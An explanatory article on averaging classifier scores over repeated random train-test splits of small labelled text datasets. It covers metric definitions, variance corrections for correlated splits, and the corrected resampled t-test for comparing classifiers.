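# Averaging scores over repeated random train-test splits in small text-classification benchmarks

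## What an average over repeated random splits is

Text classification means using a computer to sort texts into categories. A researcher might want to separate tweets that spread vaccine misinformation from tweets that do not, or app reviews that report a bug from reviews that ask for a feature. Usually, people first read some of the texts and give each one a label, which is the category it belongs to. A learning program then uses the labelled texts to build a classifier, a rule that assigns a label to any new text.

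A classifier could score perfectly on the posts it was trained on just by storing them, so researchers have to test it on other labelled posts. They divide the labelled data into a training part and a test part that share no posts, and each such division is called a *split*. With only a few hundred or a few thousand labelled posts, the score depends a good deal on which posts land in the test part. Many researchers therefore make several random splits, often ten or twenty, and publish the mean of the scores.

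### Accuracy, precision, recall and macro-F1

A test part might contain ten posts, three of which are misinformation. Suppose a classifier flags four posts, and two of them are misinformation. It has made three mistakes: two false alarms and one miss. Its *accuracy*, the share of posts it labels correctly, is 7 out of 10, or 70%.

*Precision* is the share of flagged posts that are misinformation, here 2 out of 4, or 50%. *Recall* is the share of the misinformation that the classifier flagged, here 2 out of 3, or 67%. *F1* is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays closer to the lower of the two and here is 0.57. The same calculations for the seven harmless posts give a precision of 5/6, a recall of 5/7 and an F1 of 0.77. *Macro-F1* is the average of the F1 scores, weighting each class equally regardless of size, here (0.57 + 0.77) / 2 = 0.67.

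Now suppose a second classifier calls every post harmless. Its accuracy is also 70%, but its F1 on misinformation is zero and its macro-F1 is only 0.41. *WhatsApp Vaccine Discourse (WhaVax)* (2026), a study of health misinformation in WhatsApp messages, uses macro-F1 as its main score for this reason. Reusens, Stevens and colleagues found a similar failure in *Evaluating Text Classification*, which compared eleven kinds of model on twenty datasets. On one unbalanced dataset, the language model RoBERTa had decent accuracy but the worst F1 of any model, because each of its ten trained versions gave the same label to over 90% of the texts.

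Two formulas for macro-F1 are in use. *Sentiment Analysis of Yelp Reviews* (2020) averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. The popular Python library scikit-learn averages the F1 scores of the classes, as above. On the ten posts, the Yelp formula gives 0.68 and scikit-learn gives 0.67, a difference of nearly 0.01 for the same predictions. Papers often report improvements no bigger than that.

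### The procedure

Suppose a team has 1,000 labelled posts.

1. Shuffle the posts into a random order.
2. Cut the list at 70%, so that 700 posts go into the training part and 300 into the test part.
3. Train a classifier on the 700. If the method has settings to tune, tune them using these 700 posts only.
4. Run the classifier on the 300 test posts, compare its labels with the human ones and write down the score.
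5. Set that classifier aside, go back to all 1,000 posts and start again from a fresh shuffle.
6. After twenty rounds, add up the twenty scores and divide by twenty.

*Repeated random splits* are called Monte Carlo cross-validation in *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026), ShuffleSplit in scikit-learn, and "repeated holdout" by other authors.

The method doesn't require a 70/30 ratio or twenty splits. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, lists 60/40, 70/30 and 80/20 as common ratios, with 90/10 for fairly large datasets. He also recommends *stratified* splitting, which shuffles and cuts each class separately so that both parts keep the original proportions. In his example of 150 flowers, fifty from each of three species, a purely random split can put 38, 28 and 34 in the training part and leave 12,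 22 and 16 for testing, so the species that is scarcest in training is the most common in the test part. Stratification matters more for a rare class, since an unlucky test part might contain no examples of it.

Every round splits the same 1,000 posts, so any two rounds share on average 490 of their 700 training posts and 90 of their 300 test posts. The twenty scores are therefore not independent, and their mean is less certain than the mean of twenty independent scores would be.

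### Single splits, k-fold cross-validation and fixed splits

The simplest alternative is to use a single split. *Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media* (2026) set aside one test set of 499 labelled tweets and kept 3,467 for training. This takes little computation, but the result depends on one draw.

In *k-fold cross-validation*, the researcher cuts the data into k equal parts, called folds, and tests on each fold once after training on all the others. *The Longest Month*, a study of opinions about COVID-19 vaccination, divides 3,249 labelled tweets into five folds. Each round trains on about 2,600 tweets and tests on the remaining 649 or so, and the published score is the average of the five rounds. Every tweet is tested exactly once, whereas with repeated random splits the number of times varies by chance. Over twenty 70/30 splits, a post is tested six times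 on average. But the researcher can choose any number of random splits, while five folds always give five rounds, each testing on 20% of the data. Researchers can also reshuffle the data and repeat the whole k-fold procedure. The WhatsApp study did this eight times with five folds, which makes forty rounds of training and testing.

A *fixed split* is a single published division of a dataset that every study uses. CrisisBench, a collection of posts about disasters, comes with one. *Lightweight Machine Learning for Classifying Disaster-Related Social Media Posts* (2026) uses it, with 61,164 posts for training, 8,935 for development (comparing and tuning models) and 17,356 for the final test. Scores from different papers are easier to compare when they come from the same test posts, though researchers disagree about how much to rely on a single split.

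Some studies call repeated random splits "cross validation", so the name alone doesn't reliably show which procedure a study used. Hessel and Lee (2019), in *Something's Brewing! Early Prediction of Controversy-causing Posts from Discussion Features*, use "15-fold cross validation" for fifteen random splits, each with 60% of the posts for training, 20% for development and 20% for testing. *Mapping (Dis-)Information Flow about the MH17 Plane Crash* (2019) uses "10-fold cross validation" for ten random splits in the same proportions. Readers have to check how a study split its data to know whether each post was tested exactly once.

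### Why researchers with small datasets adopted it

Labelling takes human time, so small datasets are common well beyond social media. Eve and colleagues found that more than half of the most used fifth of datasets on OpenML, a public repository, have fewer than 1,000 examples. A single test set taken from so few examples is tiny. *Negativity Spreads Faster* (2022), a study of political tweets in several languages, reports testing on roughly 100 of about 1,000 labelled tweets per language. It also reports a five-fold cross-validation over the whole set, and gives the set's small size as the reason.

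A replication by de Vos and Verberne (2021), in *Small data problems in political research*, shows what can go wrong with one split. They revisited Anastasopoulos and Whitford's 2019 guide to machine learning for public administration scholars, whose worked example was a classifier that picked out tweets in which US federal agencies appealed to their moral reputation. Anastasopoulos and Whitford had split 200 labelled tweets once at random, into 140 for training and 60 for testing, and reported a precision of 86.7%. De Vos and Verberne reproduced that figure exactly, then reran the analysis on 1,000 different random splits, changing nothing else. Precision ranged from 0.3 to 1.0, with a mean of 0.67, and only six splits matched or beat the published figure.

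They attribute this spread to an unstable model, one that changes drastically with its training tweets, but that may be only part of the explanation. The classifier found just 30% of the roughly 25 relevant tweets in each test part, so it flagged about eleven tweets per split. Precision measured on eleven tweets would have a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.14 even if the classifier never changed, and the standard deviation they observed was 0.14. Under either explanation, the 86.7% came from a lucky split, and the mean over many splits is a far better guide to what the method can do.

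### Means in published studies, and the number after the ±

Averages of this kind are easy to find in research on social media. Hessel and Lee predicted which Reddit posts would turn out controversial in six communities, each with between 1,000 and 3,900 labelled posts, and compared methods by mean accuracy over their fifteen splits. *Beyond News Contents* (2017), on fake news and the users who share it, uses two datasets, one of 182 news items and one of 240. The researchers redrew the 80/20 split ten times, though another passage gives the number as three. Each test set from the smaller dataset has about 36 items, so one more or one fewer correct prediction changes accuracy by almost three percentage points. *Towards a Data-Driven Requirements Engineering Approach* (2022) reports means over ten random splits of 6,000 app reviews but no measure of spread.

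Where a paper does print a number after the mean, it may be any of several things.

The *standard deviation across splits* measures how much the score varies between splits of the same dataset. If five splits give accuracies of 78, 80, 81, 82 and 84%, the mean is 81% and the standard deviation is 2.2 points. Running more splits does not make it systematically smaller, because it measures the spread of individual split scores.

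If the team repeatedly collected and labelled 1,000 new posts from the platform and ran all twenty splits on each new set, the mean score would differ from set to set. The *standard error* estimates the standard deviation of those means. The team can only estimate it because they have just one dataset.

A *confidence interval* is a range built so that a stated share of such ranges, usually 95%, contains the true value. A common formula is the mean plus or minus about two standard errors, so a mean of 70% with a standard error of 2 points gives a range of roughly 66% to 74%.

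The WhatsApp study reports standard deviations, *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (2023), on hate speech, reports standard errors, and *Beyond News Contents* prints a ± without explaining it. Such terms are easily confused. In *Understanding Student Perceptions of Flipped Linear Algebra Classrooms via Interpretable Machine Learning*, Laudari and Karjanto used twenty 70/30 splits to predict students' gender from survey answers rather than posts. Their mean accuracy was 86.29%, with a standard deviation of 0.63 points. They label the range from 85.21% to 87.26% an "empirical 95%" interval in one table and a "95% CI" in another, but it describes where the scores of individual splits fell and is not a confidence interval for the true accuracy. Most of the 5,100 or so records they split were also synthetic, generated from about 200 real responses, so the narrow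 spread is very weak evidence of how another 200 students would have answered.

### Two kinds of random seed

"Averaged over ten seeds" is also ambiguous. A seed is the number from which a computer starts its sequence of random numbers, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. One seed can control the shuffle that decides which posts go into the test part, while a separate seed can control a neural network's random starting values and the random order of the training examples.

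Changing only the training seed shows how much the result depends on chance in training, but not how much it depends on the choice of test posts, which stay the same. Reusens and colleagues averaged over ten runs with different seeds, which they describe as initialisations, so their standard deviations should not be taken as the spread across splits. The hate-speech study uses separate seeds for the two, with three for drawing the random splits and three for initialising the models. Citing earlier work, Eve and colleagues name data splitting as the largest of the usual sources of variation, ahead of initialisation and the order of the examples.

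### Three questions an evaluation may ask

*How good is this trained classifier?* A trained classifier is the model produced by one training run on one training set. Someone about to install it on a forum wants to know how good that model is, and can measure this directly with a single test on fresh labelled posts.

The mean score over repeated random splits estimates how well a learning procedure performs at a given training size. The procedure includes every step that turns a training set into a trained classifier, including tuning. Twenty splits produce twenty different classifiers, and the mean doesn't describe any one of them. Eve and colleagues define the target as the expected performance over all training sets of a given size that one could have drawn from the same source, and over the randomness of training. The mean is an unbiased estimate of this target, neither too high nor too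 low on average, however many splits there are. Because the target depends on training size, splitting 1,000 posts 70/30 estimates what the procedure achieves with 700 training posts. A team that then retrains on all 1,000 will probably get a slightly better classifier, since, as Raschka notes, more data usually helps.

Averaging over more random splits cannot show how well a classifier will do on future posts. Random splitting mixes old and new posts in both parts, so every test post has neighbours from the same weeks in the training part, but next year's posts will have none. *A longitudinal study of topic classification on Twitter* addresses this question by training topic classifiers on one set of hashtags and testing them on others, typically over a year or more after the training period.

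### A running example

Suppose the team with 1,000 labelled posts wants to choose between two learning procedures, which produce classifiers A and B. It draws twenty random splits, each with 700 posts for training and 300 for testing. It trains and tests A and B on the same splits, which makes this a *paired comparison*. Mean accuracy is 81.0% for A and 80.0% for B.

On a test part of 300 posts, A averages 243 correct labels and B averages 240. The team subtracts B's accuracy from A's on every split, and the twenty differences have a mean of 1.0 point and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the differences follow a normal distribution, B scores higher on about five of the twenty splits. A paper would probably print A's score in bold. Whether A is the better procedure depends on how much that three-post lead would change if the team had labelled a different 1,000 posts, and the team has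 only one set.

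## How uncertain an average over twenty splits is

If the team in the running example had labelled a different 1,000 posts, B's mean accuracy would not have been exactly 80.0%. Nadeau and Bengio worked out how much such a mean varies in *Inference for the Generalization Error* (short version 1999, longer version 2003).

### The variance of the mean

If the team repeated the study with newly collected posts, the score of any single split would vary between repetitions, with standard deviation s. Two splits of the same dataset share posts, so their scores tend to be high or low together, with correlation rho. A second split would be as informative as a second dataset if rho were 0, and would add no information if rho were 1.

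The variance of a sum of J scores has two ingredients. Each score contributes its own variance, which makes J × s². Each ordered pair of different splits contributes a covariance of rho × s², and there are J(J − 1) such pairs. Turning the sum into a mean divides the variance by J², which leaves

Variance of the mean = s² × (rho + (1 − rho)/J)

Adding splits shrinks only the (1 − rho)/J term. After a million splits the variance is still rho × s², because every split reshuffles the same 1,000 posts. If those posts are easier than is typical for the platform, all the scores come out too high, and averaging them doesn't remove that error.

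### Why rho is roughly the test share

A team with one dataset can't measure rho, so Nadeau and Bengio replace it with the test set's share of the data, which is 0.3 for a 70/30 split.

The correlation between the scores from two random splits is 0.3 if we assume, for simplicity, that whether a classifier gets a post right depends on the post and the size of the training set, but not on which posts are in the training set. Each of the 1,000 posts is then either always classified correctly or always misclassified. Two random test sets of 300 posts share 90 posts on average. The results on those 90 are the same in both splits, and the results on the other 210 in each test set are unrelated, so the correlation is 90/300.

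Under this assumption, as the number of splits grows without limit, every post is tested equally often, so the mean settles at the share of the 1,000 posts that the classifiers get right. That mean is as uncertain as the score from one test on 1,000 fresh posts.

Real classifiers break the assumption in two ways. Two classifiers trained on different sets of 700 posts sometimes classify a shared test post differently, which lowers rho. But their training sets have 490 posts in common on average, so an unusually clear set of examples improves all twenty classifiers, which raises rho. The approximation can therefore be too high or too low, as Nadeau and Bengio acknowledge. They tried it with a classification tree and a nearest-neighbour rule on small samples from a public collection of 20,000 letter-recognition examples. With 90% of each sample for training and 10% for testing, significance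 tests based on the approximation rejected true hypotheses about as often as intended, or slightly less often.

### The numbers for 300 test posts

Suppose the true accuracy is 80%. Each test post then has an 80% chance of being classified correctly, and the score on 300 posts has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 300) = 0.0231, or 2.31 percentage points. This leaves out any difference in quality between classifiers trained on different training sets, which would make s larger. With rho at 0.3, the formula gives these values, in percentage points. The last column shows the result of wrongly treating the splits as independent.

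| Number of splits | Standard error of the mean | 95% half-width | Half-width if splits are treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.31 | 4.5 | – |
| 5 | 1.53 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 1.34 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 1.28 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Infinitely many | 1.26 | 2.5 | 0 |

The team should therefore read B's score as 80.0%, plus or minus 2.6 points. Going from one split to five reduces that margin by 1.5 points. Going from five to twenty reduces it by another 0.4, and any number of splits beyond twenty would reduce it by barely 0.1 more.

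A's one-point lead is smaller than 2.6 points, but that doesn't show whether A is better. Both classifiers were tested on the same posts, so the difference between their scores can be estimated more precisely than either score, and it needs its own test. The intervals in the table are also calculated as if the posts were independent. Retweets and runs of posts by one author would make the true intervals wider.

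### Dividing by the square root of twenty

Dividing the standard deviation of scores from twenty repeated splits by √20 gives a badly wrong standard error for their average. This is the usual method for independent measurements, but scores from repeated splits are not independent.

The standard deviation across splits estimates s × √(1 − rho), because scores from the same dataset vary less than scores from different datasets. In the example, this is about 2.31 × √0.7 = 1.93 points. Dividing it by √20 gives a standard error of 0.43, but the correct value is 1.34, about 3.1 times as large. A "95%" interval built on 0.43 would contain the true accuracy only about 47% of the time.

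Dividing the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of splits underestimates the standard error, and more splits make the underestimate worse. With 1,000 splits, this method gives a standard error of 0.06 points, about 21 times too small. In Nadeau and Bengio's simulations, a test that relied on it rejected true null hypotheses at a rate they call "ridiculously high".

The 1.93 points measure how far the score of a single split typically lies from the mean over all possible splits of the same dataset. Someone who suspects that a published result came from a lucky split needs this number, and de Vos and Verberne used their 1,000 splits for that purpose. The number doesn't measure how far the mean itself lies from the true value.

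A simple correction is to multiply the standard deviation across splits by √(1/J + test size/training size) instead of √(1/J). For twenty 70/30 splits the factor is √(0.05 + 0.43) = 0.69, and 1.93 × 0.69 gives back the 1.34 points. Because the standard deviation is estimated from only twenty scores, the 95% interval should extend 2.09 standard errors either way instead of 1.96. A reader who finds a mean and a standard deviation from twenty 70/30 splits can therefore take the mean plus or minus 1.45 standard deviations as the 95% interval.

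De Vos and Verberne's replication used 200 tweets. Dividing its standard deviation of 0.14 by √1,000 would give a standard error of 0.004, but the corrected factor gives about 0.09, and an interval from roughly 0.49 to 0.85 around the mean of 0.67. This is only a rough guide, since precision depends on how many tweets the classifier flags and is not a simple average over test posts. But 200 labelled tweets are clearly too few to estimate the precision to the nearest percentage point, no matter how many random splits are averaged.

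### Why the scores cannot supply rho

The repair depends on an assumed value of rho. It would be better to estimate rho from the twenty scores, but this is impossible.

If one platform has an s² of 4 and a rho of 0.25, and another has an s² of 6 and a rho of 0.5, the variance across splits, s² × (1 − rho), is 3 on both. A researcher would therefore see the same amount of scatter in twenty scores from either platform. But the variance that remains however many splits are averaged, rho × s², is 1 on the first platform and 3 on the second.

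No cleverer combination of the scores gets round this. A quadratic estimator multiplies scores together in pairs, gives each product a weight and adds them up. If μ is the true mean score, a score multiplied by itself has an expected value of s² + μ², and a score multiplied by a different one has an expected value of rho × s² + μ². Let A be the total weight on products of a score with itself and B the total weight on the others. The expected value of the estimator is

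A × (s² + μ²) + B × (rho × s² + μ²)

The variance of the mean doesn't depend on μ, so μ must cancel, which requires B = −A. This leaves A × s² × (1 − rho), a multiple of the variance across splits. That cannot equal s² × (rho + (1 − rho)/J) for every rho. When rho is 1, for example, the estimator gives zero but the true variance is s². Linear terms don't help because they only add multiples of μ.

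Nadeau and Bengio prove a stronger result as Proposition 3 of the 2003 version. As Eve and colleagues restate it, no linear or quadratic combination of the results gives an unbiased estimate in general, even if it uses the result for every individual test example. Eve and colleagues also cite a 2004 proof by Bengio and Grandvalet that, for k-fold cross-validation, no estimator built from the errors of a single run is unbiased for every possible distribution of the data. These results don't rule out estimates that are slightly wrong on average, and they don't apply to someone who has several independent datasets.

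Nadeau and Bengio also propose an estimate of the average score's variance that should be too large rather than too small. The researcher cuts the dataset into two random halves, runs the whole repeated-splits procedure on each, and takes half the squared difference between the two means. Because the halves share no examples, this is an unbiased estimate of the variance for a smaller training set, and they expect scores to vary more when training sets are smaller. The researcher repeats the cut several times and averages the results. They found five to ten repetitions sufficient.

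For the team, this estimate would probably be very cautious, because each half has only 500 posts. Keeping the test part at 300 leaves 200 for training, compared with 700 in the real evaluation. Ten repetitions with twenty splits in each half would also take 400 extra training runs.

### A range over splits from 200 students

A narrow range of scores can be misleading. In their survey study, for example, Laudari and Karjanto take the small spread of their twenty accuracies, a standard deviation of 0.63 points, as a sign of a reliable pattern in the data.

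Each test part held about 1,530 of the 5,100 records. With test parts of that size, the score of any classifier with 86% accuracy would vary across splits by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.74 points, because different records land in each test part. The observed standard deviation of 0.63 points is close to that, so the spread mainly reflects the number of records.

If the records came from 5,100 different students, the corrected interval would be 86.29% plus or minus 0.91 points. That is slightly narrower than the published "empirical 95%" range of 85.21% to 87.26%, so a range over splits isn't always too narrow. But only about 200 students answered the survey. Laudari and Karjanto estimated, separately for men and women, how often students gave each answer to each of ten questions. They generated new records by drawing a gender and ten answers from those frequencies. Any chance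 pattern in the original responses therefore carried over into both the training and test records. Drawing each answer separately also lost any link between a student's answers that gender didn't explain.

Testing a fixed classifier on 200 real students would give a confidence interval with a half-width of about 4.8 points at this accuracy. Laudari and Karjanto write that the generated records are not independent observations, and reshuffling all 5,100 records cannot measure the uncertainty that comes from surveying so few people.

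### The case that averaging does more

Under the approximation, an average over twenty 70/30 splits is about as uncertain as a score from a single test part roughly three times as large, and adding more splits can't raise that factor above 3.3. Eve and colleagues argue that averaging often reduces uncertainty considerably more than this.

They measure the benefit by what they call the *sample gain*, which is how many times larger a single split's test set would have to be to match the precision of the mean over many splits. If a study tests on 200 posts per split and the gain is 5, the mean is as precise as one test on 1,000 posts.

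To measure it, they needed to know how good each trained classifier really was, so they took very large datasets and pretended to have small ones. Their text data were 650,000 Yelp reviews rated from one to five stars.

1. Set aside 600,000 reviews, enough to measure any classifier's accuracy almost exactly.
2. Draw a small dataset of 1,250 from the remaining reviews.
3. Make twenty 80/20 splits and fine-tune a language model on each, which means continuing the training of a ready-made model on the labelled reviews.
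4. For each split, subtract the classifier's accuracy on the 600,000 reviews from its score on the 250 test reviews, and average the twenty differences.
5. Repeat with 50 small datasets, and see how much this average varies.
6. Find how large the test part of a single split must be for its error to vary equally little.

With a test share of 20%, the approximation predicts a gain of about 4.2 after twenty splits. The measured gains for three language models were 7.4 for BERT (95% interval 5.2 to 11.1), 11.1 for XLM-RoBERTa (7.9 to 16.7) and 6.1 for the larger Qwen3-0.6B (4.3 to 9.8). Four image classifiers trained to find cancer in tissue scans had gains between 7.6 and 11.1.

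The intervals are a little too optimistic. When Eve and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, intervals computed from 50 datasets contained the true value about 90% of the time, and the estimates tended to be 3 to 14% too high. The evidence that the Qwen result is above 4.2 is therefore weak, but the general pattern is hard to explain by chance.

This happens because different classifiers make different mistakes. The approximation treats a shared test post as the same observation twice, but if two classifiers disagree about it, the second result adds information. The simulations support this. Ridge regression, a linear method that changes little from one training set to another, had a gain of 4.1 after twenty splits and 4.8 after 200, almost exactly as the approximation predicts. The gain rose from 6.8 to 9.9 for a small neural network, and from 8.6 to 14.8 for a deliberately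 unstable method that draws new random features for every fit.

Tuning can strengthen the effect. Tuning the neural network's settings separately within each split raised its gain after twenty splits from 6.8 to 14.2. The gain stayed about the same for an ensemble of decision trees, for which tuning produced nearly the same settings each time.

### What the sample gain leaves out

In step 4, Eve and colleagues subtract each classifier's true accuracy from its test score. This removes what they call training instability, the variation in true accuracy between training runs. Their gain therefore describes how precisely the twenty scores measure the average true accuracy of the particular twenty classifiers they trained. A paper about a learning procedure usually makes a broader claim that also covers the classifiers the procedure would produce from other training sets.

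The part they remove can be large. At a training size of 1,000, they found that the difference between the true accuracies of BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, each averaged over all twenty splits, had a standard deviation of 3.2 points across small datasets. At least one model's average must therefore have had a standard deviation of 1.6 points or more. The remaining noise from testing was smaller. A single test on 250 reviews has a standard deviation of at most 3.2 points, and for BERT, averaging over the splits divides the variance by 7.4, which reduces the standard deviation to at most 1.2 points.

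Eve and colleagues also report that the subtraction typically reduces the covariance between splits by a factor of ten to a thousand. Some of that reduction is specific to their simulations, which generate a new prediction task for every dataset. Still, shared training data clearly accounts for much of the correlation between unadjusted scores.

Suppose the team's classifier had a sample gain of 7. Dividing the single-split half-width of 4.5 points by √7 gives 1.7 points, which is reasonable for the average accuracy of the twenty trained classifiers but too narrow for the learning procedure. The 2.6 points from Nadeau and Bengio's approximation are a better default. The approximation overstates the test noise when classifiers disagree a lot and leaves out training instability, and these two errors may not cancel. For a language model fine-tuned on a few hundred posts, even 2.6 points may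 be too small.

### New splits or new training runs

Many papers on neural networks keep one test set and train several times with different random seeds. Eve and colleagues compared this with drawing new splits, using the same amount of computation. They simulated 1,000 datasets and fitted each method twenty times per dataset, either on twenty new splits or on one fixed split.

| Method | Gain from 20 fresh splits | Gain from 20 runs on one split |
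|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Ensemble of decision trees | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| Small neural network | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| Random features | 9.3 | 2.3 |

A gain of 1.0 means the extra runs did not make the average less uncertain. Ridge regression involves no randomness, so its twenty fits on the frozen split were identical. For the other methods, repeated training averages out the mistakes that depend on the random start, but not the effect of drawing easy or hard test examples. The standard deviation of the averaged error was 1.7 to 2.0 times smaller with fresh splits than with repeated runs on the frozen split.

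This experiment used simulated regression with 100 training examples, so the exact figures don't transfer to tweets, but the reasoning does. If a paper averages ten seeds on one test set of 300 posts and the runs mostly make the same mistakes, the half-width is still close to 4.5 points.

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), by Bouthillier and colleagues, ranks data splitting as the largest source of variation, above others such as the search for good settings. Eve and colleagues cite it for this ranking.

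### How many splits to run

For a stable classifier, the formula puts the half-width within 0.3 points of its floor after ten 70/30 splits and within 0.15 after twenty. Nadeau and Bengio similarly found in simulations that using more than fifteen splits did little to improve their tests' ability to detect real differences. An unstable classifier can benefit from more splits, as the simulated gains at 200 show, but the extra precision concerns only test noise.

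Eve and colleagues propose a way to decide after three splits. The team would do the following:

1. Take each pair of splits and find the posts that both of them tested, about 90 with a 70/30 ratio.
2. For each of those posts, write 1 for each classifier that got it wrong and 0 for each that got it right.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two classifiers' columns, and combine the three pairs.
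4. Multiply by the test share, 0.3.

The result is the *redundancy*, and the expected gain from J splits is roughly J / (1 + (J − 1) × redundancy). If the correlation between mistakes is 0.9, the redundancy is 0.27 and twenty splits give a gain of about 3.3. If the correlation is 0.4, the redundancy is 0.12 and the gain is about 6.1. A team with high redundancy can stop early, while a team with low redundancy has reason to continue to twenty. Using five splits instead of three makes the estimate about a third less noisy.

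Eve and colleagues give no fixed cut-off. They tested the rule on 12,150 simulated regression runs, which they sorted into three equal groups by redundancy after three splits. No run in the highest-redundancy group had a gain of 8 or more after twenty splits, while about a third of the runs in the lowest-redundancy group had a gain of at least 7. High redundancy is therefore a good reason to stop, though more splits may not help much even when redundancy is low.

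The rule works only for scores that are averages over individual posts, such as accuracy. Macro-F1 isn't such an average, so a team that reports it could only use the redundancy of its plain errors as a stand-in. The rule also ignores training instability. It saves only computing time, and experiments at this scale often need little of it. Twenty splits of Qwen3-0.6B with 1,000 reviews for training took Eve and colleagues about eleven minutes on an H100 graphics processor, not counting the huge extra test set their experiment required. For a simple classifier that trains in seconds, the team might as well run a hundred splits and skip the calculation.

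Random splits have no special advantage over repeated k-fold cross-validation here. On the tissue scans, twenty random splits gave gains of 6.8 to 10.2, and four rounds of five-fold cross-validation gave 6.6 to 8.5. For each classifier, the two results lay within each other's 95% intervals.

### How large to make the test part

A larger test part makes each score more precise, but it leaves fewer posts for training. How much it improves the precision of the average depends on the number of splits. The next table uses the same formula for 1,000 posts and keeps accuracy at 80%, although a real classifier would usually do a little worse with less training data.

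| Train/test ratio | Training posts | 95% half-width, 1 split | 95% half-width, 20 splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 900 | 7.8 | 3.0 |
| 80/20 | 800 | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| 70/30 | 700 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| 50/50 | 500 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The train-test ratio strongly affects the uncertainty of a score from one split but hardly affects that of an average over twenty, because by then most posts have been in a test set. Under the approximation, adding splits lowers the uncertainty towards about 2.5 points at any ratio, a limit set by the 1,000 labelled posts. A smaller test share only means that more splits are needed to approach this limit. With a 90/10 ratio, fifty splits give an uncertainty of 2.7 points.

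A team that runs many splits can therefore train on more of its data in each one, which brings the estimate closer to the accuracy of the classifier the team will eventually train on all 1,000 posts. Nadeau and Bengio describe a training part five to ten times the size of the test part as normal when averaging over splits, or ratios between about 83/17 and 91/9. The common 70/30 ratio makes more sense for a single split than for an average of twenty.

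Rare classes are the main reason to keep the test part large. If 5% of the posts are misinformation, a test part of 100 posts contains about five of them, and missing one more lowers recall by about 20 points. Because F1 is a ratio, its average over many tiny test parts can also differ from the F1 that the same classifiers would get on one large test part.

Stratified splitting keeps the number of rare posts steady from split to split. Eve and colleagues found that it made no detectable difference for three image classifiers on data with balanced classes. A fourth classifier often failed to learn and gave nearly every image the same label, so its accuracy depended on the mix of classes in the test part. Stratification halved the variance of that classifier's accuracy on a single split. Eve and colleagues recommend stratifying for every classification task because it takes almost no extra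 work.

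## Testing whether one classifier beats another

Over the same twenty splits, A averaged 81.0% and B 80.0%. A significance test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a lead of one point or more, in either direction, if the two learning procedures were equally good. This probability is called the *p-value*, and the assumption that the procedures are equally good is called the *null hypothesis*. Researchers usually call a difference significant if p is below 0.05. When the procedures are equally good, a test that works as intended therefore finds a significant difference, a *false positive*, in at most 5% of studies.

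### Why both classifiers need the same test posts

Suppose two other classifiers, C and D, label the same 300 test posts. C gets 249 right (83%) and D gets 234 right (78%). Calculated separately, the 95% intervals are 78.7% to 87.3% for C and 73.3% to 82.7% for D. These overlap by four points, so a reader might conclude that the test set is too small to tell C and D apart.

But C and D are both right or both wrong on most posts, and those posts give no information about which is better. Suppose only C is right on 22 posts and only D is right on 7. If the two were equally good, each of these 29 posts would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 7 would occur less than 1% of the time. Such a split is strong evidence that C is better, even though the intervals overlap.

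As Raschka (2018) explains in *Algorithm Comparison*, checking whether confidence intervals overlap is much like running a test that assumes two independent test sets. For C and D, that assumption gives the difference a standard error of 3.2 points, while a calculation from their 29 disagreements gives 1.8. The overlap check is too strict even when the test sets are independent, because two equally wide 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006.

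Pairing also helps with repeated splits. When A and B share a split, an easy test set raises both scores, and most of the rise cancels in the difference between them. If the team had run B on twenty different splits of the same 1,000 posts, the uncertainty of the lead would grow by only about a tenth, because all forty splits would draw on the same posts. But the team would then have no split-by-split differences, which it needs to estimate that uncertainty.

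### Two t-tests on the same twenty differences

The twenty differences between A and B have a mean of 1.0 point and a standard deviation of 1.5. An ordinary t-test divides the mean by its standard error, calculated as if the differences were independent:

t = 1.0 / (1.5 × √(1/20)) = 1.0 / 0.34 = 2.98

For twenty differences, this test gives a p-value of about 0.008 and a 95% interval from 0.3 to 1.7 points. A paper using it would report that A is clearly better.

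The *corrected resampled t-test*, which Nadeau and Bengio proposed, corrects the standard error in the same way as for a mean score:

t = mean difference / (standard deviation × √(1/J + test size/training size))

With J = 20 and a 70/30 ratio, the sum under the square root is 1/20 + 300/700 = 0.479. The standard error becomes 1.5 × √0.479 = 1.04 points, so t is 0.96 and p is about 0.35. The 95% interval for A's advantage runs from −1.2 to 3.2 points, so the same twenty differences are compatible with A being either better or worse.

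Switching to the sign test or Wilcoxon's signed-rank test doesn't avoid the problem, because both, like the ordinary t-test, treat the splits as independent when researchers apply them to the twenty differences. B won about five of the twenty splits, and the sign test, which only counts wins, gives p = 0.04 for a result of 15 to 5.

The corrected test is easy to compute in a spreadsheet. *Corrected test statistics for comparing machine learning models on correlated samples* describes an R package, correctR, with versions of the test for random splits, k-fold cross-validation and repeated k-fold cross-validation. The package has a Python counterpart, correctipy.

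### How often the ordinary t-test is wrong

The false-positive rate of the ordinary test can be calculated if the differences are normally distributed and every pair of splits has the same correlation. The test's t value is then too large by a factor of √(1 + J × rho/(1 − rho)), which is 3.1 for twenty splits with rho at 0.3. A correctly calculated t of 0.68 therefore passes the threshold of 2.09, and two equal procedures produce a t at least that large about half the time. The table gives the share of comparisons between equal procedures that would be significant at the 5% level under the ordinary test.

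| Number of splits | rho = 0.02 | rho = 0.15 | rho = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 21% | 35% |
| 20 | 9% | 34% | 51% |
| 100 | 26% | 65% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 88% | 92% |

A team with enough computing time could make almost any two equal procedures look different.

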